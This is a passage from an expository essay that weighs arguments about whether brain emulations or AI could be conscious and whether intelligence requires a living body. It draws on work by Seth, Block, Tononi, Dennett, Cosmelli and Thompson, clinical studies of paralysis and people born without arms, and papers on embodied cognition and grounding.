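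Even single cells stay alive by continually rebuilding their own parts and boundaries, a process biologists call *autopoiesis*. A computer doesn't do this, and neither does a car factory, which makes cars rather than its own parts. Seth connects this process to experience through the *free energy principle*, a mathematical theory according to which living things persist by keeping a certain quantity low. Under some standard assumptions, that quantity can be treated as prediction error. He therefore sees one continuous process running from metabolism to experience, with no level at which an engineer could separate the program from the living system.

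Seth admits that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he accepts that a new kind of artificial life might be conscious. His reasoning explains why human experience is so concerned with the body, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that only living things could have experiences. Human vision also evolved to keep people alive, yet cameras detect light without being alive. Seth would answer that detecting light is a function and seeing red is not, which is a reason to doubt the comparison but not evidence that life is necessary for experience.

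The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries on the paper, and even sympathetic ones criticise its foundations. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the focus on biology but rejects the idea that action serves prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in a den where little surprises him, but he has to leave it to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether any were fertilised, so good timing can't improve their predictions. If Godfrey-Smith is right, biological naturalists need a different account of why life matters.

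Kleiner argues that engineers could build most of the features Seth mentions. AI researchers already use predictive processing, and some chips work in continuous time. If such features are enough for consciousness, suitably designed machines will be conscious. If biological naturalists respond by choosing whatever features machines still lack, they will have to keep changing their theory as technology improves. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the view that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. That would exclude any machine made from a formal description, but it leaves unexplained what those organisms do have in common.

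Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of living and engineered material and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that probably nobody can set convincing limits on what conscious things can be made of.

### Block's meat machines

Block's 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* defends the more limited possibility that brains and computers perform the same computations but only the brain's mechanisms for performing them produce experience. Block distinguishes a computational *role*, such as adding two numbers, from its *realiser*, the mechanism that carries it out, and calls processes at the realiser's level *subcomputational*.

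Block told Mindscape that, unlike Seth, he cares about mechanisms, not materials. Neurons made of other materials, with different charged atoms, might be conscious if they worked in a similar way. An emulation on ordinary chips would lack those mechanisms because it only calculates their effects. He considers this view about as plausible as its rival and says he has no strong evidence for it.

Block's main candidate is the brain's chemical signalling. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on the paper, he considers whether chemical synapses matter because they let neurons inhibit one another, but concedes that some electrical synapses do this too. He also considers the role of chemical synapses in learning. The post supports the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's view that the theory still lacks a mechanism. If a chemical affects experience by changing which neurons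 fire, anything else that changed their firing in the same way should have the same effect. If it affects experience in some other way, nobody has identified how. Block thinks that explaining why biology matters would take a breakthrough.

The choice between these views also affects how we compare animals with AI. A sophisticated AI is more likely to be conscious than an ant if computation matters most, but the ant may be more likely to be conscious if subcomputational biology matters most. However, according to the post, neuroscientists find sophisticated computation in ant brains too.

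### Does the brain compute differently?

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their position *biological computationalism*. They accept that brains compute but argue that brains do so differently from digital computers. Spikes are discrete events within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. Large-scale activity and small-scale processes shape each other, so nobody can separate the algorithm from the tissue. The need to save energy also influences how the whole system is organised. They conclude that a conscious machine may need a new kind of hardware, not just a better program, though the machine might not have to be alive.

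These differences are real, but they could affect efficiency without affecting experience. A digital emulation can also represent continuous quantities with errors no larger than the brain's own noise, and can model processes at several scales. Milinkovic and Aru need to explain why a system must physically have these features to be conscious, when calculating their effects is enough to produce the same behaviour.

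Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more general reason in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). A chip's voltages vary continuously, and he argues that the chip computes only because someone decides to treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. On this view, computation depends on a conscious being, so it can't produce consciousness. Like Searle, Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

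The weakness of this argument is that a chip does much of the sorting itself. Each transistor circuit responds in nearly the same way to any voltage in the range for 1, and in another way to any voltage in the range for 0, whether or not anyone is watching. People choose the names of the two states, but not how one state causes the next. Someone could still doubt that such causes are enough for experience, but that doubt doesn't follow from people naming the states.

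Kleiner and Ludwig give a different argument in *The case for neurons*, based on how computer chips are made. Manufacturers design and test chips to follow their specified computations and suppress any deviation. If consciousness changes how a system's states develop, beyond what the computation specifies, it can't do so on such a chip, so the chip isn't conscious. The conclusion follows only if consciousness has such effects. If it did have them in human brains, an emulation would have to calculate them to behave like a person.

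### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* gives a reason, unrelated to life, to deny that emulations are conscious. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, a researcher works out how the system's present state constrains its past and future states, then finds the way of cutting the system in two that weakens this constraint the least. Φ is the amount of constraint lost in that cut.

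If two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position, cutting the connection in either direction loses information, so Φ is above zero. If A controls B but B has no effect on A, cutting only the direction from B to A loses nothing, so Φ is zero. For the same reason, a network in which signals flow only forwards has no consciousness on this theory, however intelligent its output.

In a brain, neurons act on one another directly and in loops. In a conventional computer running an emulation, the memory cells that store the neurons' voltages don't act on one another. A processor reads the number in one cell, calculates its effect on another and writes the result, using the same circuits for each pair of neurons in turn. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, therefore look at the computer's transistors and not at the simulated neurons. Each transistor connects to only a few others,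 so they expect the machine to break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, and to be no more conscious when running a perfect copy of a brain than when running a spreadsheet.

According to the theory, a machine made of silicon neurons with the same physical connections as a brain could be as conscious as the brain. If someone moved an uploaded person from such a machine to an ordinary computer, the upload could therefore lose consciousness, yet it would go on talking as before. Chalmers's argument makes this hard to believe, but supporters of the theory accept it because they think experience depends on physical structure, not behaviour.

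The theory is highly controversial, partly because of what else it implies. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates that does nothing anyone would call thinking could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a problem with testing the theory. For any network with loops, someone can in principle build a larger one without loops that gives the same responses. The two networks would get the same results on every behavioural test, although according to the theory only the one with loops is conscious.

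## Would intelligence survive a move into a different body?

Whether or not an emulated brain had experiences, it might think badly without the body it came from. The change-of-body argument is meant to answer this worry. In full, it runs:

1. A person with an ordinary human body can reason, plan and learn.
2. In principle, surgeons could disconnect the person's brain from that body and connect it to a different one, such as a robot with cameras and motors.
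3. The brain processes behind reasoning, planning and learning would carry on much as before.
4. So the person would still be intelligent.
5. So intelligence is not tied to one particular kind of body.

An emulation of the brain could control the robot instead, or a simulated body in a virtual world, and the same argument would apply.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, which is partly an empirical claim. Injuries and conditions present from birth have cut many people off from parts of their bodies, and psychologists have tested how well they think. The argument concludes only that a brain could manage with any of several bodies, not that it could manage without one.

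### Dennett's second body

In *Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) tells a story in which the Pentagon sends him to recover a warhead from a mile beneath Tulsa. The warhead's radiation harms only brains, so surgeons in Houston remove his, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He looks at his own brain, but he can't make himself feel that he is inside the vat looking out. During the mission the radio links fail one after another, leaving him a brain in Houston with no body. The technicians play Brahms straight into his auditory nerve, put him to sleep for most of a year and connect him to a new body. He has to get used to a different voice and different muscles, but his mind seems unchanged.

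The technicians then reveal that they also built a computer copy of his brain, which has been receiving the same signals all along. A switch determines whether the brain or the copy controls the body. He flips it back and forth, even in the middle of a sentence, and notices no difference. The story therefore covers both a living brain and an emulation controlling a new body.

Dennett's story makes the conclusion easy to believe but gives little evidence for it, because he assumes that the operation works. He later called such thought experiments "intuition pumps". Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, quote his warning about them: "They're not arguments, they're stories." The second body in the story is also human, so even if we accept the story, it doesn't cover a move into a robot.

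Some comic details in Dennett's "Where Am I?" point to a real difficulty. Dennett can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, because the alcohol stays in his body's blood and never reaches his brain. When aspirin doesn't relieve his sprained wrist, he has to ask Houston to add codeine to the vat. By the same logic, his brain would receive none of his body's hormones. After the links fail he panics, but without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline. He goes on reasoning anyway, and even believes he has found a proof that the soul is immaterial. Critics of the argument doubt that a real brain could keep reasoning under these conditions.

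### Paralysis

People with *locked-in syndrome* are awake and aware but can't speak or move anything except, typically, their eyes. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The rest of the brain is mostly undamaged, so these patients offer a test of whether an adult needs to move in order to think.

Schnakers, Majerus and colleagues (2008) tested ten people who had been locked in for between one and six years and who answered with eye movements. A later review, *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes* (Moro, Beccherle and colleagues, 2023), reports that these patients had no extensive deficits and struggled only towards the end of the tests, probably because they were tired. However, *Evidence of persisting cognitive impairment in a case series of patients* (2009) reports lasting problems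 among nine patients, compared with 16 healthy people. Damage outside the brainstem might explain some of these problems, since in another study the patients with specific difficulties also had damage to the thalamus or cortex. Moro and colleagues add that patients who can only choose between offered answers may be taking an easier test than the standard one.

This is good evidence that adults can keep most of their intelligence after losing almost all control of their muscles. It is weaker evidence that intelligence would survive the loss of a body, because locked-in patients can usually still feel their bodies, and their hearts, guts and glands keep working.

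An injury high in the spinal cord removes feeling as well as movement from most of the body, and the cognitive effects are worse. Moro and colleagues reviewed 59 studies and found frequent problems with attention, planning and mental speed, while vocabulary and other long-established knowledge were preserved. Estimates of the share of people affected ranged from 17 to 60 per cent. *The Sir Ludwig Guttmann lecture 2023* cites an estimate that, a year after the injury, the odds of cognitive impairment are about 18 times those of uninjured people.

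It is hard to know what causes the cognitive problems seen after spinal injury. Accidents that break the spine often injure the brain too. People with spinal injuries are also prone to interrupted breathing during sleep, unstable blood pressure, pain and fatigue, and often take several medicines. If the loss of signals from the body caused the problems, higher injuries should do more harm, because they cut off more of the body. Only 2 of 14 studies in an earlier review found that pattern. Other studies found that people paralysed in all four limbs did worse on tests of attention and mental speed than people who could still use their arms, even after allowing for slower hands. But higher injuries also disturb blood pressure and breathing more, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause.

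Sritharan, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Altered functional connectivity underpins cognitive changes in chronic spinal cord injury*, removed one of these explanations by excluding anyone with a diagnosed brain injury. They tested 26 people with spinal injuries, on average 13 years after injury, and 26 uninjured people of similar age. Participants named as many words as they could in one minute for each of seven starting letters. The injured group produced 15 per cent fewer correct words. Brain scans showed that injured people did worse when certain areas for movement and touch were more closely coupled to deeper regions during the task. The researchers suggest that the disrupted areas may interfere with thinking. If so, a transplanted brain might do better with a substitute source of bodily signals than with none.

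Even if all of that 15 per cent came from losing contact with the body, the loss would be modest. Someone who would otherwise have found 100 words would find 85, and could still do most intellectual jobs. Step 3 requires only that the person keep enough ability to count as intelligent. But these patients, too, kept most of their connections to the inside of the body. Hormones still reached their brains in the blood, and the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, bypasses the spinal cord. No patient has lost the whole body, so nobody has observed the extreme case that Dennett imagines.

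### People born without arms

Paralysed adults' brains might still be drawing on years of past movement, but people born without arms have no such experience of reaching or grasping. According to *motor simulation* theories, people understand an action by rehearsing it in the parts of the brain that control movement. If that rehearsal were essential, people born without arms should struggle to understand what others do with theirs.

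*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments in which the prediction failed. People born with absent or severely shortened arms were as good as others at recognising, predicting and remembering arm movements, though individuals varied. They also made the same mistake as others, seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its true position, unless the position ahead would have been awkward for a real arm. Psychologists had treated this error as a sign of motor simulation.

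Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found an exception, which they describe in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). They tested three more people born without arms, for a total of eight, and compared them with 27 controls. In one experiment, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, and participants saw longer and longer clips until they could name the action. Those born without arms needed no more of the clip than the controls. In another, participants saw the actor only as 12 moving dots at the head and main joints. The table gives the median number of actions recognised, out of 20 of each kind, for the seven participants born without arms but with legs.

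| Group | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| Controls | 14 | 17 |

When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised almost all of them. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of dot display. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded in 2016 that vision alone was enough to recognise actions even in such sparse displays, but they now think motor simulation helps when an action is hard to make out.

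So experience of having arms helps people understand arm movements when conditions are poor, but they can do without it in ordinary conditions. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) points out that people born without arms have watched other people use theirs all their lives, so they may be rehearsing what the action looks like instead of how it feels to perform. The results count against the view that understanding an action requires a body that can perform it, but they don't show that understanding needs no bodily experience at all.

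### Borrowed bodies and extra limbs

Moving into a new body would also require the brain to accept and control it. The sense of owning a body is surprisingly easy to shift. In *If I Were You*, Petkova and Ehrsson (2008) fixed two cameras to the head of a mannequin, pointing down at its torso, and showed the images to volunteers through a headset. When the volunteers looked down, they saw the mannequin's body where their own should have been. An experimenter then stroked each volunteer's abdomen and the mannequin's with identical rods. Volunteers reported that the mannequin felt like their own body after two minutes of synchronized strokes, but not when the strokes were out of time.

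To check that people weren't just saying what was expected of them, the experimenters moved a knife across the mannequin's abdomen and measured how much the volunteers sweated. They sweated more after synchronised strokes than after unsynchronised ones, and more for a knife than for a spoon. In another experiment, 20 volunteers shook hands with an experimenter while seeing themselves through cameras on her head. When the two squeezed hands in time with each other, a knife near her wrist alarmed the volunteers more than a knife near their own.

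The illusion failed when the researchers replaced the mannequin with a green box of the same size, so someone moved into a box-shaped robot might never feel that the robot was them. That could be distressing, but crane drivers can operate a crane well without feeling that it is part of them. Viewpoint also matters. Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010), in *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality*, found that men could feel they owned a virtual girl's body when they saw it from her position. These experiments measured ownership and didn't test whether anyone's reasoning changed.

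People can also learn to control parts that no human body has. In 2013 William Steptoe, Anthony Steed and Mel Slater gave players of a virtual-reality game a body with a long tail, which they learned to steer by moving their hips. Dani Clode, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported in 2024 on fitting an extra robotic thumb to the hands of 596 people aged 3 to 96. The wearers controlled it by pressing down with their toes, and 98 per cent could move objects with it within a minute.

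Brain implants come closer to the surgery in step 2, because they bypass the body's own nerves and muscles. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to speak or move her limbs since a brainstem stroke many years earlier. Electrodes in her motor cortex recorded neural activity while she imagined moving her arm, and a program translated it into movements of a robotic arm. She used the robotic arm to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. The next year Jennifer Collinger and colleagues described a paralysed woman who could steer a robotic arm in three dimensions on her second day of training and, within 13 weeks, could control seven kinds of movement, including turning the wrist and grasping. In 2025 Karunesh Ganguly's team reported that a man paralysed by a stroke had used a robotic arm for seven months with hardly any readjustment of the software.

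The software accounts for some of this success, and as the digital sphinx showed, a trained interface can supply nearly all of a body's skill at walking. That is less of a concern here because the patients supplied the intentions, which the software turned into movements. An adult brain can evidently learn to control unfamiliar machinery, just as engineers can now run one control model on robots of different shapes. But everyone in these studies still had a living human body, with a robotic part added to it.

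### A mind that grew up in a body

All this evidence also concerns minds that developed inside human bodies. Cosmelli and Thompson explain that the body's influence begins early. In young animals, muscles twitch during sleep, and the resulting sensations help match the spinal cord's reflexes to the shape of the limbs. Such movements also help organise the brain's map of the body's surface.

A person who moved into a robot would keep the results of this development, much as someone who moves to a country without libraries still knows what they have read. So the argument can't show that a mind could have formed in the robot from the start. This hardly matters for brain emulation, because an emulation of an adult brain would copy whatever that brain had already learned through its body, but it matters much more for an AI that has to learn everything itself.

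One of Cosmelli and Thompson's examples suggests that development may leave more flexibility than they imply. Researchers let infant ferrets hear sounds as if through adult ears. As a ferret grows up, neurons in the hearing areas of its brain change how they respond to a sound's location, and the experiment suggested that this change came entirely from the growth of the ears. The ears clearly matter, as Cosmelli and Thompson say, but the infants' brains also seem to have coped at once with ears they had not grown up with.

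### Would the vat have to be a body?

Cosmelli and Thompson's main objection is that philosophers imagine the brain in a vat without asking what the vat would have to do. A brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. A steady drip of nutrients would not keep it working, because its needs change from moment to moment and from place to place. When one patch of neurons becomes active, the blood vessels around it have to deliver more oxygen and glucose, in response to chemicals that the active cells release.

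The brain also regulates its own supply of glucose. When it needs more, it signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, which raise the level in the blood. Cortisol then acts on the brain and adjusts the signal. A vat would break this loop unless it had adrenal glands or something that did their job. The senses pose a similar problem. The signals in the optic nerve have to change whenever the brain moves the eyes, so a recording could not replace them.

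Cosmelli and Thompson argue that engineers who met all these demands would have built a "surrogate body", a system that regulates the brain, is regulated by it and deals with the outside world. They conclude that consciousness probably belongs to a whole living system and not to the brain alone. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue more firmly that the minimum biological requirements for consciousness include a living body.

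This is a strong objection to the idea that a brain could carry on as normal in a jar, but a much weaker one to the change-of-body argument, because a surrogate body is a different body from the original. Cosmelli and Thompson allow that some of its parts could be synthetic, provided they did the same work as the originals. Like a brain and body, an engine and its cooling system regulate each other, but a mechanic can replace the radiator without changing how the car drives.

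Their argument is also about consciousness, not performance. To turn it into an objection to human-level AI, a critic would have to add that a brain without the right bodily signals would think badly. There is some reason to believe this. Cosmelli and Thompson cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that the brain continually maps the state of the body and that this map underlies the sense of self. They also cite Jaak Panksepp, who traced basic emotions and motives to a region of the midbrain where signals about the body converge. A brain cut off from its organs might therefore lack motivation, and Mandelbaum has the same worry about emulations. On this view, Dennett is too optimistic in imagining panic without a pounding heart, since a brain in that condition might be unable to panic properly, or to care about getting out.

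### How much of a body is enough?

The natural reply is to give the emulation a simulated body as well. Many of the vat's duties would then disappear. Simulated neurons can't starve, so the program needs a blood supply only where blood flow or its chemistry changes how neurons signal. What remains is a set of loops, which a program could run like this:

1. The emulated brain detects a threat and sends spikes towards the simulated adrenal glands.
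2. The program raises the numbers that stand for adrenaline and cortisol in the blood.
3. The simulated heart beats faster, and simulated sensors in the arteries report this to the brain as spikes.
4. Cortisol reaches receptors on the emulated neurons and changes how they respond.

The chemistry in these loops would take little computing power, because hormones change slowly. Half the adrenaline in the blood disappears within about three minutes, so updating its level ten times a second would be ample. A thousand such chemicals would need 10,000 updates a second, compared with the 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> that some simulations would need for the brain's synapses. Eyes, skin and muscles would take far more work. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and all their signals would have to match what the emulation was looking at.

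According to this reply, a brain copied from a human probably does need a constant exchange with something that behaves like a body, and builders would have to model glands and organs as well as neurons. But that body need not be alive or human in shape. A simulated liver, for example, has to release the right substances into the simulated blood, but it need not contain liver cells.

It is unclear how detailed the rest of the simulated body must be. Cosmelli and Thompson cite work on the sea slug *Aplysia*, whose feeding muscles carry out part of the control themselves because they respond slowly and in ways that depend on their recent activity. A model that treated muscles as simple motors would miss this. The evidence from paralysis suggests that an emulation could reason quite well with crude muscles and little sense of touch. There is no similar evidence about hormones and signals from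 the organs, because no patient has lived without them. Builders would probably have to find out by trial, adding detail until the emulation stopped getting better at its work.

The reply also doesn't answer Cosmelli and Thompson's own claim about consciousness, because a simulated body isn't alive, however well it imitates a living one.

### Still intelligent, or still the same person?

At the end of Dennett's story, he flips the switch during a lecture and another mind takes over, furious and relieved. The brain and its computer copy had begun to think differently two weeks earlier, and this mind had since been trapped in a body it could feel but not control. There are now two minds with the same past, and neither knows which of them is the original brain.

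Philosophers disagree about which of them, if either, is Dennett. On psychological views, which go back to John Locke, a person goes wherever their memories and character go, so an upload could be the same person as the original. Copies are a problem for these views, because two uploads with different lives can't both be identical to one earlier person. Some philosophers therefore say that a person survives only if there is a single successor, or a clear closest one. On biological views, a person is a living organism, or at least a living brain, so the computer copy is either a new person or not a person at all. Derek Parfit argued that people should care about whether someone in the future will be connected to them by memory and character, rather than about identity itself. An upload might provide that connection whether or not it counts as the same person.

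The case for human-level AI doesn't depend on which of these views is right, though the question is urgent for anyone thinking of having their brain scanned and destroyed. Suppose the biological view is right, and the computer in Houston is a newcomer that falsely believes it grew up as Daniel Dennett. It can still finish his lecture, answer questions from the audience and plan the trip back to Houston to ask for a second body.

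## Does intelligence need a body at all?

Paralysed patients and people born without arms learned to think in living bodies, and an emulated brain would keep what the original brain learned in one. A language model has never had a body, so the change-of-body argument doesn't apply to it. Theories of *embodied cognition*, according to which thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world, therefore pose a separate challenge to AI.

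These theories differ on why intelligence would need a body. The *development claim* is that a mind can become intelligent only by growing up in a body, though it might manage without one later. The *exercise claim* is that a mind needs a body whenever it uses its intelligence. The *constitution claim* is that bodily activity is part of intelligence, as moving one's legs is part of walking. An AI that became a good engineer without ever having a body would refute the first two claims but not the constitution claim, because its defenders could deny that the AI's work was intelligent.

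### Skilled coping

Dreyfus made a form of the exercise claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that people get through most of life by practical skill, often called *skilled coping*, and that no set of rules could capture it. *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (Wolfendale, 2021) gives the example of making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is more typical of human problem-solving than proving that there are infinitely many primes. Defenders of embodiment add that abstract thought grows out of such coping, so AI researchers who began with logic should have begun with practical skill.

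Wolfendale objects that whatever makes thought possible need not also limit it. The brain locates a noise using shortcuts suited to the distance between the ears, but it doesn't follow that all thinking consists of such shortcuts. Mathematics is the best counterexample. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture how it would work. Several mathematicians eventually found a way, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. They were all thinking about the same surface, even though they didn't all have the same senses.

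Dreyfus's target was also programs that follow explicit rules, so neural networks avoid much of his criticism even without a body.

### Robots without internal models

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system's internal states must be grounded in the physical world, a claim he called the *physical grounding hypothesis*. He concluded that builders had to connect the system to the world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output were "no longer of interest".

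Brooks's robots had no central map or plan. The first, Allen, used sonar and three layers of simple rules. In the lowest layer, each echo acted as a force pushing the robot away from the object, and the force was stronger the closer the object was, so Allen sat still until someone approached and then moved away. The middle layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, could chase moving objects without hitting them, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks concluded that a robot doesn't need a detailed model of the world if it senses the world often enough.

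Brooks also argued from the timing of evolution. By his dates, the first vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do both.

The timing suggests that movement and perception were hard for evolution, not that a designer has to solve them first. AI researchers could start from the enormous amount people had already written, whereas evolution had no writing to start from. Brooks considered whether researchers might start with symbols and skip the rest, but answered that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. That was a good reason to build robots his way, but it wasn't evidence that a system that only reads and writes must reason badly.

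In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) named embodiment and *situatedness* as two cornerstones of his approach. Situatedness means dealing directly with one's surroundings as they change. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without building robots. A program working in an operating system or a database is situated in a real environment without having a body, and experiments with it are cheaper than with robots.

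### How symbols get their meaning

In *The symbol grounding problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself, not only to the people who read them. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner could look up definitions for ever without finding out what any word refers to. Harnad proposed connecting the names of categories to what the senses pick up. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

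The grounding argument is closest to the constitution claim, but it is about meaning, and it requires senses, not limbs or a living body. A system with a camera might meet that requirement. The argument also doesn't imply that a system without grounding would perform badly.

### Bodies that keep themselves alive

The best-known version of the constitution claim is *enactivism*, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argue that an animal's body and way of acting help determine what its world is like. The colours it sees, for example, depend on its eyes and way of life as well as on the light. They deny that a mind works by building an inner picture of a world whose features are already fixed.

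Enactivists connect this to autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually rebuild themselves. Sugar is food to a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to stay alive. A robot could collect sugar just as well, but it would have nothing at stake.

In 2024 Johannes Jaeger and colleagues used a similar idea to argue for limits on what machines can do. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, they have to decide which of countless facts are relevant to it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no algorithm can fully reproduce the ability. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* likewise treats embodiment as a living system's dependence on surroundings that matter to it. It expresses doubt that engineers could re-create this dependence, or control the result if they did.

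### Recent calls for embodied AI

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a body. Their definition of AGI is close to human-level AI. One of their arguments is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A planner can't choose a route without knowing which routes are feasible, and that depends on the height of the ceilings, the strength of the floor and the size of the body.

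They also argue that language leaves too much out. Whether someone can eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether the person is allergic to it and whether it is made of wax. They point out that even an explanation of ripeness ultimately rests on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade.

Somebody must have eaten bananas for anyone to know which ones are ripe, but the system that answers the question need not have eaten any. A person with a lifelong banana allergy can still tell, and a planner can read the height of a ceiling from a drawing, as architects do.

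Tan and Jaiswal add that no agreed test for AGI exists, so the most convincing demonstration would be a robot that coped with ordinary life for a long time. They may be right about what would convince people, but that doesn't make a body necessary for intelligence, since a person with locked-in syndrome would fail the same test though intelligent.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) make a claim in *Position* about how intelligence develops: language models learn from a fixed collection of data, whereas people learn by acting and seeing what happens. They cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens on a carousel. Both kittens saw the same things, but one controlled the movement while the other rode along, and only the active kitten's vision developed normally. Yet the passive kitten also had a body and lacked control over what it saw, so the experiment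 is evidence that learning requires action, not that it requires a body.

Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" broadly enough that an AI could qualify without a robot or a simulated animal to control. They count anything that can sense, affect and learn from its environment, including a router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network. They also expect that personal assistants based on language models could become embodied "within a symbolic realm".

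### Is grounding enough?

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment much more narrowly, as presence in physical space. A program that acts and learns entirely online counts as embodied for Paolo and colleagues, but not for Ma and Narayanan. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers is about what "embodiment" means.

By *grounding*, Ma and Narayanan mean a consistent connection between symbols and things outside the symbols. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and argue that a system with four properties would satisfy all of them:

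1. **Motivation.** The system must rank some states above others. Patterns among symbols don't provide a ranking, so it has to come from outside them. This requires grounding.
2. **Prediction.** The system must anticipate what comes next. Language models do this very well using the statistics of text, so it requires neither grounding nor a body.
3. **Understanding of causes.** The system must act and observe what changes. It can do this in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one.
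4. **Learning from experience.** The system must be able to tell better results from worse ones, which requires grounding, and then improve. Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go in this way without a body.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, because three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body.

Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence doesn't need a body is better than their argument that it needs grounding. The first works if the four properties are enough for intelligence and a system without a body could have them all. For the second to work, it must also be true that every intelligent system has at least one of the three properties that depend on grounding. They point out that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions, but this doesn't rule out an intelligent system that combines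 prediction with abilities that aren't on their list.

We can test their account of causes with an example. Suppose a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by ten percentage points, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases. A hospital's records might show these recoveries.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
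| All cases | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

A system that saw only the totals would conclude that the drug was harmful. If it could assign the drug by coin toss, each group would contain about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. About 70 per cent of the treated patients would recover, compared with 60 per cent of the others. So acting helps, as Ma and Narayanan say, and the system could do it by sending instructions to a clinic.

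But the system doesn't have to run the trial itself. It could read a report of someone else's trial, which is how most doctors learn that a drug works. It needs new experiments only for questions that existing evidence can't answer. Ma and Narayanan are therefore too strict in requiring the system itself to interact with its environment, and relaxing that requirement strengthens their case against needing a body.

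They also imagine an AI agent that has to earn money online. It keeps its own files, writes software, sells coding work and shifts its effort towards whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers money and passes identity checks when the agent asks. An AI without a body may need a person's help with such jobs, but the agent still does all the planning.

Ma and Narayanan concede that AI with a body will probably become intelligent first, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. So far, though, systems that work mainly in text are far ahead of robots.

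### Could something think without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether even the senses are necessary for thought. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. He thinks such a being is possible because it seems conceivable and no theory gives a good reason to rule it out. Psychologists have evidence that some concepts, such as red, depend on the senses, but much weaker evidence that all concepts do, including those of numbers.

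A pure thinker could do arithmetic, conclude that it exists, wonder what causes its thoughts and form scientific hypotheses about how unknown quantities are related. But it could not fully grasp what red or walking is, and it probably couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would supply that connection if the pure thinker could exchange messages with people, because it could learn the name "Obama" from them, as most people who have never met him do.

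The fact that a being seems conceivable is fairly weak evidence that it is possible. An enactivist could say that Chalmers has imagined only something that resembles thinking. Chalmers replies that an AI that did only this would still be on a par with a human who thinks, and that is enough for the performance standard. He accepts that a baby without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. The development claim may therefore be true of humans even if it is false of minds in general.

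He also cites evidence from language models. The text-only version of GPT-4 usually scored about the same on standard exams as the version that also took images. In other studies, models trained on text about colours represented the relations between colours in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-trained models to control a body. Text seems to convey much of the practical background that Dreyfus thought a computer would lack.

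### What blind people know about colour

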